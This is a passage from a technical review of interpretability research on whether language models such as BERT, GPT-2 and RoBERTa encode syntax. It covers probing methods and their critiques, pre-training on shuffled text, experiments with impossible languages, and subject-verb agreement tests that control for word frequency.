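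They also failed on sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", where, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", the nearest noun is not the subject. The 2019 blog post had shown that subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large in four sentences with intervening nouns, but Diego-Simón and colleagues used 80,000 constructed sentences, so their result is stronger evidence.

Researchers still use the structural probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses a 64-row probe matrix and scores 42 kinds of grammatical relation separately. But Graichen and colleagues found that probing in general has declined, possibly because researchers have become more aware of its limitations.

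### Control tasks

A probe might learn the grammar itself and use the hidden states only to identify the words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang built two control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. For finding a word's head, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They computed the selectivity of probes on ELMo's first layer, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

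| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe compares two hidden states through a single matrix. The probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary attachments slightly better than the English ones, so its 92.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes the English attachments. Such probes are larger than they need to be. Cutting the hidden layer of the tagging probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

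Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, which has no hidden layer, and Hewitt and Manning had already run a similar check on it. If the probe could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words, it would have done well on ELMo's word vectors without context, but it recovered only 27% of the links from them. The probe's own learning therefore doesn't explain all of its accuracy on vectors with context, although it may explain some of it.

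Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject selectivity as a standard in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

### The effort behind a score

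Accuracy also doesn't show how much data, or how large a probe, it took to reach a score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's hidden states, but only Alice has the grammatical labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob using as few bits as possible. Sending one of 45 tags without any prediction takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If both have a probe that gives the right tag a probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits.

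Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. Both then train identical probes on these labels and use them to send the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first portion,

total bits = t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(next portion | its hidden states, earlier portions)

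If the hidden states encode the labels in a simple way, a few examples are enough to train a good probe, and most of the labels can be sent in few bits. A second version counts the total bits needed to send the labels and describe the probe's parameters. The two versions gave similar results.

A probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors got 96.3% of the random control tags right but only 93.7% of the real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. Description length, measured with an online code, showed the reverse, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

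They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Given two linked words, the probe predicted the grammatical relation between them.

| Hidden states | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 80.9 | 175 |
| Layer 1 with random weights | 90.3 | 106 |
| Layer 1 of trained ELMo | 94.0 | 74 |

The accuracies for random and trained layers differ by less than four points, but the code is 43% longer with random weights, which is clearer evidence that training made the relations easier to recover. Even so, compared with word vectors, the random layer shortened the code about two-thirds as much as the trained layer did, just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. The experiments also tested only ELMo and gave the probe the links in advance, so they are stronger evidence that ELMo's states encode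 grammatical relations than that they encode whole trees.

### Whether a hidden state can add information

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical label and I(T; S) their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the label. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and no computation can add information about T that the sentence lacks. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, it doesn't lose any either, because the states would in principle be enough to reconstruct the sentence. Therefore

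I(T; hidden states) = I(T; S)

The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different hidden states. By this measure, BERT has exactly as much information about syntax as the printed sentence, so we could learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Hidden states can make the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but is much harder to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing measures ease of extraction, but argue that researchers need a rigorous definition of ease. Description length is one candidate. The structural probe tests more narrowly whether a single linear transformation of the hidden states is enough to make squared distances between word vectors approximate the distances between words in the parse tree.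 Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep network could parse more accurately from the same states, but chose the simpler probe because it tests a specific hypothesis about how the states encode the tree.

Pimentel and colleagues also used large probes in 11 languages to estimate how much more grammatical information multilingual BERT contains than fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. For the relation between a word and its head, it was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%.

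The 12% figure for English makes the gain look smaller than it is. The English labels have 4.48 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.00 remains with fastText and 0.45 with BERT, so BERT removed more than half of what fastText had left. In several languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The probes had too little data to extract everything, so even these estimates depend partly on how easy the information is to extract.

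### Nonsense words

A probe could also guess many links from meaning. Someone who knew only the words "chef", "cooked" and "soup" could probably guess who did the cooking. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English sentences with invented words that had suitable endings, which left the parse trees unchanged. They trained probes on the hidden states of the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for normal text, then tested the probes on both kinds of sentence.

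On ordinary sentences, BERT's correlation with the true distances under the structural probe was 0.078 higher than that of a baseline that always gives the most common tree for a sentence's length. On nonsense sentences, this lead shrank to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a baseline that links each word to the next. A related probe, trained to get the links right instead of the distances, recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average, but with this probe BERT still led a baseline of context-free vectors and word positions by 20.4 points.

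Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on text in which meaning helped them recover parse trees, so they had learned to use it. They might do better after training on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words to try this. The models had not been trained on nonsense sentences either.

The strong baselines are a separate reason for caution. Five words can form only 125 undirected, unlabelled trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of relation would raise the number to more than a billion.

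Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that a word's surprisal had little effect on whether a probe recovered that word's syntactic links in ordinary text. They suggest that probes should therefore be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep dependencies. But an unexpected real word still has a meaning, so this finding doesn't undermine the Jabberwocky result. Researchers can also test what probes rely on by applying them to models trained on sentences with shuffled words.

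### Partial parses in left-to-right models

GPT-2 predicts each word before seeing the whole sentence, so a finished tree can't explain its predictions. Eisape and colleagues looked for partial trees, using sentences such as "Even though the band left the party went on". A reader who has reached "party" will probably take "the party" as what the band left. The next word, "went", shows that "the party" is instead the subject of a new clause.

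The structural probe linked "party" to "left" at first, then to "went" once GPT-2 had read that word. GPT-2's hidden state for "party" can't change when the model reads a later word, but the minimum spanning tree changed because the new hidden state for "went" was closer to "party" than the one for "left" was. However, a spanning tree has to connect every word, so it can't represent a subject whose verb hasn't appeared yet.

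Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, it can read the next word, attach the second tree on the stack to the top one, or do the reverse. In "the dog bit", it reads "the" and "dog", attaches "the" to "dog", reads "bit" and attaches "dog" to "bit". After "the band left the party", the parser can attach "party" to "left", which makes "party" the object, or it can read the next word, in which case "party" can still become the subject of a later verb.

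The most successful probe applied a small neural network to the hidden states of the head words of the top two trees on the stack. It parsed more accurately than a probe based on distances or one without an explicit stack. It also reflected GPT-2's predictions. When "performed" replaced "left", so that "the party" could hardly be an object, GPT-2 gave "went on" a higher probability, and the probe gave a higher probability to leaving "party" unattached.

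This probe is non-linear, so it could be doing some of the parsing itself. To test whether GPT-2 uses the information, Eisape and colleagues changed its hidden states in small steps:

new h = h + ε × (gradient of the probe's probability for the chosen action)

The gradient is the direction in which that probability rises fastest, and ε is a small number. GPT-2 then computed its predictions from the altered states. Changing them towards the reading in which "the party" is a subject made continuations like "went on" more probable, and changing them towards the other reading favoured continuations in which it is an object. The effect was significant at several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. It was strongest at layer 2 of the smallest, where continuations of the first kind became about eight times as probable. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, which would be about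 twentyfold.)

These interventions are better evidence than any probe score that GPT-2 uses partial parses, but Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms and studied only one kind of ambiguity in English. Interventions based on the other two probes did not have the expected effect. Even with the best probe, the results for continuations that fitted both readings or neither did not match the predictions, so the interventions may have affected more than the parse.

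## Training on sentences with shuffled words

English shows who did what to whom mainly through word order, which is the only difference between "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". A model trained on scrambled sentences should therefore learn little English grammar, though it can still learn which words tend to occur together. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained such models to find out how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from co-occurrence alone.

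### Seven versions of RoBERTa

Sinha and colleagues used the base size of RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters, and trained it by masked prediction on 16 gigabytes of English books and Wikipedia articles. They made seven versions and trained each one three times from different random parameters:

- Natural text.
- Shuffled words: each sentence has its words in a random order, with no word in its original position.
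- Shuffled blocks (three versions): blocks of two, three or four consecutive words stay intact, and their order within the sentence is random.
- Frequency only: the text consists of words drawn at random according to their frequency in the whole corpus, so words from the same sentence no longer occur together.
- No positions: the text is natural, but the network lacks the vectors that mark each token's place. Without them, a masked model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

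They then fine-tuned every version on ordinary English, using tasks from GLUE and a harder test called PAWS. In PAWS, the model decides whether two sentences that share most of their words are paraphrases. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is the average drop in accuracy compared with the version pre-trained on natural text, across all tasks scored by accuracy.

| Pre-training | QNLI | MNLI | RTE | SST-2 | PAWS | Average loss |
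|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 73.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 | – |
| Shuffled four-word blocks | 91.7 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 1.3 |
| Shuffled words | 89.1 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 3.3 |
| Frequency only | 66.9 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 83.2 | 58.6 | 18 |
| No positions | 77.6 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 57.2 | 18 |
| None (random parameters) | 62.2 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 82.0 | 56.6 | 21 |

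Pre-training on natural text raises the average score on these tasks by about 21 points, and pre-training on shuffled words raises it by about 18. Word frequency alone raises it by only about three. The averages leave out CoLA, which tests whether a model can identify acceptable English sentences and uses a different measure. Shuffling lowered the CoLA score from 52 to 31, but the standard deviation for natural text was 21, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

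A model could do well after shuffled pre-training because the task doesn't require word order, or because the model learns to use word order when fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, then tested the models on natural ones. Accuracy barely fell on QNLI and QQP, so those tasks hardly require word order. It fell clearly on the others, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS, where the models must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning.

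### Parse probes and agreement

Sinha and colleagues also trained probes to recover parse trees from the hidden states. They compared the results with a test of subject-verb agreement on Wikipedia sentences that Tal Linzen and colleagues collected. Each sentence has at least one other noun between the subject and its verb. As with minimal pairs, the model has to give the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

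| Pre-training | Parse links, non-linear probe (%) | Parse links, linear probe (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled four-word blocks | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled three-word blocks | 85.9 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| Shuffled two-word blocks | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled words | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Frequency only | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

Shuffling four-word blocks doesn't change the linear probe's score, but it lowers agreement by 24 points. The non-linear probe recovers 80% of the links even from the model trained on frequency alone, whose training text contained no sentences.

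The probe can learn from almost 40,000 parsed sentences in natural order, as long as the hidden states preserve the words and their positions. The agreement test includes no such training. During shuffled pre-training, "The keys to the cabinet are" might have appeared as "cabinet the are keys the to", where nothing connects "are" to "keys" rather than to "cabinet". Training on such text gives the model no basis for matching the verb to its subject rather than to another noun.

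Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, sorted the links by length and found that the model trained on shuffled words came closest to the natural one on links between adjacent words. The results also depend on the choice of probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* applied the simpler structural probe to this shuffled model and found none of the patterns it had found in five models trained on natural text.

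The behavioural evidence is less uniform than the agreement column suggests. On minimal pairs by Rebecca Marvin and Linzen, the model trained on natural sentences scored 88% and the one trained on shuffled sentences scored 71%. But on sentences in which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had replaced words with random ones of the same kind, the two models scored 69% and 68%, with standard deviations above ten points.

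Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence explains most of the success of masked pre-training, because it gives fine-tuning a useful starting point. Their results support this for GLUE, but don't show that a model trained on natural text learns only co-occurrence, since that model got 91% of the agreement sentences right. Sinha and colleagues also suggested that the benchmarks might be too easy to measure linguistic ability.

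### The order that survives shuffling

The model without position information did far worse than the one trained on shuffled words, even though it was trained on natural sentences. This may be partly because it couldn't identify which words in a long passage belonged to the same sentence, or learn word order during fine-tuning. Ravishankar and colleagues investigated whether the shuffled text still contained information about order, which could also help explain the difference.

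They first trained a linear classifier to predict, from the hidden states of two words, which came first in an ordinary sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the natural model, 72% for the model trained on shuffled words and 50% for the model without position vectors. The shuffled model received position vectors along with the test sentences, so this result shows that it keeps track of positions, but not that it learned which word orders are valid in English. Still, something in its training must have made positions useful.

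Ravishankar and colleagues found three such reasons. The most important is that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". These pieces stay together and in order when the words are shuffled, so the model can lower its loss by attending to neighbouring positions.

Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs when shuffled. If no word may stay in its place, "she sleeps soundly" can become only "sleeps soundly she" or "soundly she sleeps", and each keeps one pair. Finally, some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences than in long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this last effect by training very small models on randomly drawn words. The models learned about positions when short and long sentences had different word frequency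 distributions, but not when all the words came from the same one.

So the models trained on shuffled words could learn from more than co-occurrence, which somewhat weakens Sinha and colleagues' explanation. However, the order that survived shuffling was mostly among pieces of words and close neighbours, and it was not enough for the models to learn grammatical agreement.

### Tasks that need word order

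Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks. In one, the model has to identify what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well, so the model has to use word order to work out who did the explaining. The scores below are accuracies, except for ReCoRD, which is scored by overlap with the right answer.

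| Task | Natural | Four-word blocks | Shuffled words | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Pronouns, filtered (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

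Shuffling lowered scores by less than two points on average on COPA and one other task, and by an average of 8.1 points on the remaining six. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Pre-training on shuffled text removed more than half of the advantage over guessing that the model trained on natural text had. On WSC, the model trained on shuffled text did no better than the one trained on frequency alone.

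ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations, which probably explains why shuffling mattered so much on these datasets. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences didn't make up for the missing word order on either one, although it largely had on GLUE.

### Training tasks without linguistic meaning

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) left the text intact and changed what the model had to predict. They trained BERT-base on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different tasks. One was ordinary masked prediction. The other four were detecting shuffled and randomly replaced tokens, predicting only the first character of a hidden token, predicting a number computed from its characters, and predicting a random label from 0 to 4. The number was the remainder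 after dividing the sum of the characters' standard numerical codes by 5.

The table gives the average GLUE score after fine-tuning and the accuracy of three probes. The probes predict whether the subject is singular or plural, which phrases are at the top of the parse tree, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

| Training task | GLUE | Subject number | Top phrases | Swapped words |
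|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden token | 79.8 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Shuffled or replaced tokens | 79.8 | 88.7 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| First character | 76.7 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Number from the characters | 75.2 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Random label | 56.4 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 68.9 |

Alajrami and Aletras infer that the training data and the size of the model may matter more than the task, and that models mainly learn co-occurrence. The results fit the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from them. The number the model has to predict looks meaningless to a person, but the hidden word completely determines it. The codes for "is" add up to 220, which leaves a remainder of 0, while those for "are" add up to 312, which leaves 2. A model that knows the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are" can therefore predict the number better, so the task still rewards learning grammar.

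Only the random labels remove this reward, and scores then drop sharply. Even so, a smaller, four-layer BERT trained on random labels averaged 68.1 on GLUE, compared with 74.7 after masked prediction. Most of that 68.1 must come from fine-tuning.

### Impossible languages

All these experiments used masked models. Large left-to-right models can also handle shuffled words in their input. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave such models written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and tested whether they could extract the answers. When the words of the reasoning were in random order, the models scored between 62% and 90%. Shuffling the tokens, which breaks up words, reduced the score to 1.3% for one model and 3.3% for another. But these models were trained on natural text, so the result doesn't show what a left-to-right model can learn from scrambled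 text.

Noam Chomsky and other linguists had argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from them. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training GPT-2 small from scratch on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text, with five runs for each.

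English had the lowest perplexity throughout, and a random shuffle of each sentence had the highest. A fixed reordering for each sentence length had the next highest, followed by shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens, in that order. Reversed text was only slightly harder to learn than its control.

The random shuffle is a poor test of the linguists' claim because it makes the text less predictable. Randomly ordering ten different tokens can add up to log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits of entropy per sentence, and no learner could predict this added randomness. The fixed reorderings are a better test because each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one original. The entropy per sentence therefore stays the same, so a higher loss means that the language was harder for GPT-2 to learn. Kallini and colleagues argue that shuffling makes a language harder to learn because it disrupts information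 locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together.

Kallini and colleagues examined one altered grammar in more detail. In the control language, a marker for singular or plural directly follows the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the altered one, it comes four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". GPT-2 learned both rules but predicted the marker better in the control. The researchers also exchanged hidden states between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the model kept the subject's number. In both languages, this information stayed at the subject until about layer 3 and then moved to the last token before the marker. Probes for phrase type barely distinguished the models, even though their surprisals differed, much as in the RoBERTa experiments.

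Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that this comparison does not separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance. The altered rule both requires counting and separates the marker from the verb, while the control does neither. Linguists claim that human languages allow distant relations based on phrases but not ones based on counting. A fairer test would compare the counting version, "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", with a control that puts the marker after the object, "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". The objection applies only to the counting experiment, not to the fixed shuffles.

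### Other languages and larger models

Two studies of GPT-2 in several languages reached opposite conclusions. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, with about 10 million words in English. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its scrambled versions at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But GPT-2 didn't separate real languages from impossible ones across the whole set, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for it to predict than English shuffled in windows of three.

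*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared real and altered versions of nine languages. GPT-2 did better on the real version in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would predict. It did better on the real version in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbours, but in only two of nine when it swapped the first and third tokens. That second swap changes very little of a sentence, so it could hardly affect the average loss. Ziv and colleagues also used different training text, tokens and learning-rate settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could have changed the outcome.

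Findings on reversed text conflict as well. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for natural text. This gap is far larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found, but it comes from a single run on each kind of text.

Jeffrey Bowers argues in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that models learn several impossible languages easily and struggle mainly with random ones. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people can learn impossible languages too. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Futrell and Mahowald think it is more useful to ask which learning biases explain a model's successes and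 failures. Kallini and Potts make a similar proposal in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025). They suggest changing the design of models, for example by limiting their memory for earlier words, and testing whether this brings the results closer to human languages.

Larger models might not share GPT-2's difficulties. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on altered English. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity over its control, in per cent.

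| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages by relying on meaning more than on grammar. But Llama and Qwen were already pre-trained on natural text, so the experiment tests how well a model that knows English adapts to a scrambled version of it. The models also differ in their original training data and vocabularies, so comparisons within the Qwen family are the most reliable. In the Qwen models, the penalty for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. The penalty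 for random shuffling grew with size, which would be expected if larger models get better at predicting ordinary English but can't predict a random order.

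## Grammar tests that control for word frequency

The subject of a sentence often comes right before its verb, so a model can usually get subject–verb agreement right by matching the verb to the nearest noun or by repeating a frequent sequence such as "keys are". To test whether models follow a rule instead, researchers have removed these shortcuts, first from the test sentences and later from the training text.

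### Intervening nouns

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM to predict from the words before the verb whether it would be singular or plural. The LSTM was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. But a version given only the common nouns, in their original order, was wrong in 4.2%, so about 95% of the sentences hardly test grammar.

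The informative sentences contain attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Matching the verb to the nearest noun always fails if that noun is an attractor. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6% and the nouns-only version's reached 84%, so the full network must have used other words to find the subject. It relied heavily on function words such as "that". When the only attractor was in a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with such a word and 25% if it didn't, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

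This network had learned from labels that gave each verb's number. An LSTM of the same size trained on next-word prediction was wrong in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than guessing on the hardest ones. Google's best language model at the time, with about a billion parameters, was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough for a network to learn agreement.

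### Grammatical nonsense

Two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned this conclusion with a better-tuned LSTM, trained to predict the next word in about 80 million words of Wikipedia. On Linzen's sentences with attractors, this LSTM did almost as well as the network trained on verb number.

Gulordava and colleagues also noticed that a model could pass the test by using the meanings of words instead of grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it can pick the right verb form because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, and kept the function words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". *What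 can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that a model also can't rely on frequent word sequences in such nonsense sentences.

The test covered four languages, with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the original sentences and, after the slash, on the nonsense versions. Guessing would score 50%.

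| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram model | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On the nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as always choosing the more frequent form, so the LSTM's scores can't come from stored five-word sequences. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, about three points more than the LSTM. Among the 68 LSTMs trained for each language, those with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement. This supports the idea that learning grammar helps a model predict words, although larger networks might just be better at both.

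The English result is weaker than it looks because it comes from 41 original sentences of two kinds, whose scores moved in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, agreement accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%, so associations between words had probably helped a lot. For two verbs joined by "and" or "or", accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5% because the replacement words were less often ambiguous between noun and verb.

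*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) discusses the objection that a model could also pass many of these tests by copying the number of the first noun to every verb. In "the girl the boys like is", copying from "girl" correctly gives "is". Copying fails after "The toys that the boy", where the next verb has to agree with "boy". Linzen and colleagues' network trained on verb number got 37 of 40 such sentences right, so an LSTM can learn more than copying. The network was less reliable over longer stretches, and got "The houses that the man from the office across the street" wrong.

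### Noun frequency and verb frequency

Even in a nonsense sentence, some words are more common than others. Two studies of transformers appear to disagree about whether this affects agreement.

Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and a third transformer, Transformer-XL. They put each of several hundred nouns into random sentences built from ten templates, some for verb agreement and some for "himself" and "themselves". For the simplest template, a sentence's score was

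score = ½ × [log p(The horse walks) − log p(The horse walk) + log p(The horses walk) − log p(The horses walks)]

A noun's score was the average over 500 such sentences per template. Nouns that scored high on one template or in one model tended to score high in others. But a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores, even though the most common nouns occurred more than 10,000 times as often as the rarest.

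Yu and colleagues also taught BERT and GPT-2 invented nouns, the singular "wug" and the plural "wuz", by fine-tuning them on five sentences. The models then handled the new nouns about as well as real ones in sentences that used "is" or "are", or "himself" or "themselves". If five examples are enough, the models should handle all common nouns well, but they did not do well on many of them, and Yu and colleagues could not explain why.

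Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) studied verb frequency in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so they could count how often it had seen each word. The table compares BERT's error rates, in per cent, with those of two simple strategies. A subject-verb pair counts as seen if the two words occurred together in at least one training sentence.

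| Strategy | Ordinary text, seen pair | Ordinary text, unseen pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more common subject–verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

In nonsense sentences, BERT did nearly as well on new subject–verb pairs as on familiar ones. A lookup table of pairs would do no better than chance on the new ones, so this is good evidence that BERT had learned something more general than particular pairs.

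But BERT's errors depended strongly on how common the verb's two forms were in its training text. In nonsense sentences, it was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect form, and 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat" is 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

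To test whether frequency caused these errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training data, then put back a controlled number of those sentences and trained new models. When a verb's singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the verb became more frequent. When the correct form's frequency stayed fixed, errors increased as the other form became more common.

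These results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' because the two studies varied different parts of the sentence. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For a verb with a right and a wrong form,

log [p(right | context) / p(wrong | context)] = log [p(right) / p(wrong)] + log [p(context | right) / p(context | wrong)]

The first term on the right measures the relative frequency of the two verb forms. If the wrong form is 16 times as common as the correct one, this term is −4 bits, and the context has to favour the correct form by more than 4 bits to outweigh it. The subject's frequency has no such direct effect, because the subject is part of the context, which is the same for both forms.

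Yu and colleagues' score also hides any preference for a common verb form. If a model gives "walk" a bonus because it is common, the bonus lowers the difference for "horse" and raises the one for "horses" by the same amount, so it cancels out in the score. Their results support the claim that models learn whether a noun is singular or plural about as well for rare nouns as for common ones, but not the broader claim in their title. They acknowledge that they did not test verbs.

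BERT could have the rule and still show a frequency effect, because relying on frequency makes sense when it is uncertain which noun is the subject or whether a rare verb form is singular. Wei and colleagues tested this with two probes. One read the number of the required verb from the hidden state at the gap, and the other read the number of a given verb form from the hidden state at that verb. For rare verbs, the probes' combined errors roughly matched BERT's errors. This is consistent with BERT having the rule but not yet having learned the verb's number, which seemed to take 10 to 100 examples.

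The explanation fails when one verb form is much more common than the other. BERT kept predicting the more common form, even though the probe recovered the verb's number equally well at every frequency ratio. BERT therefore encoded the number without always using it to predict the verb.

### Removing a construction from the training text

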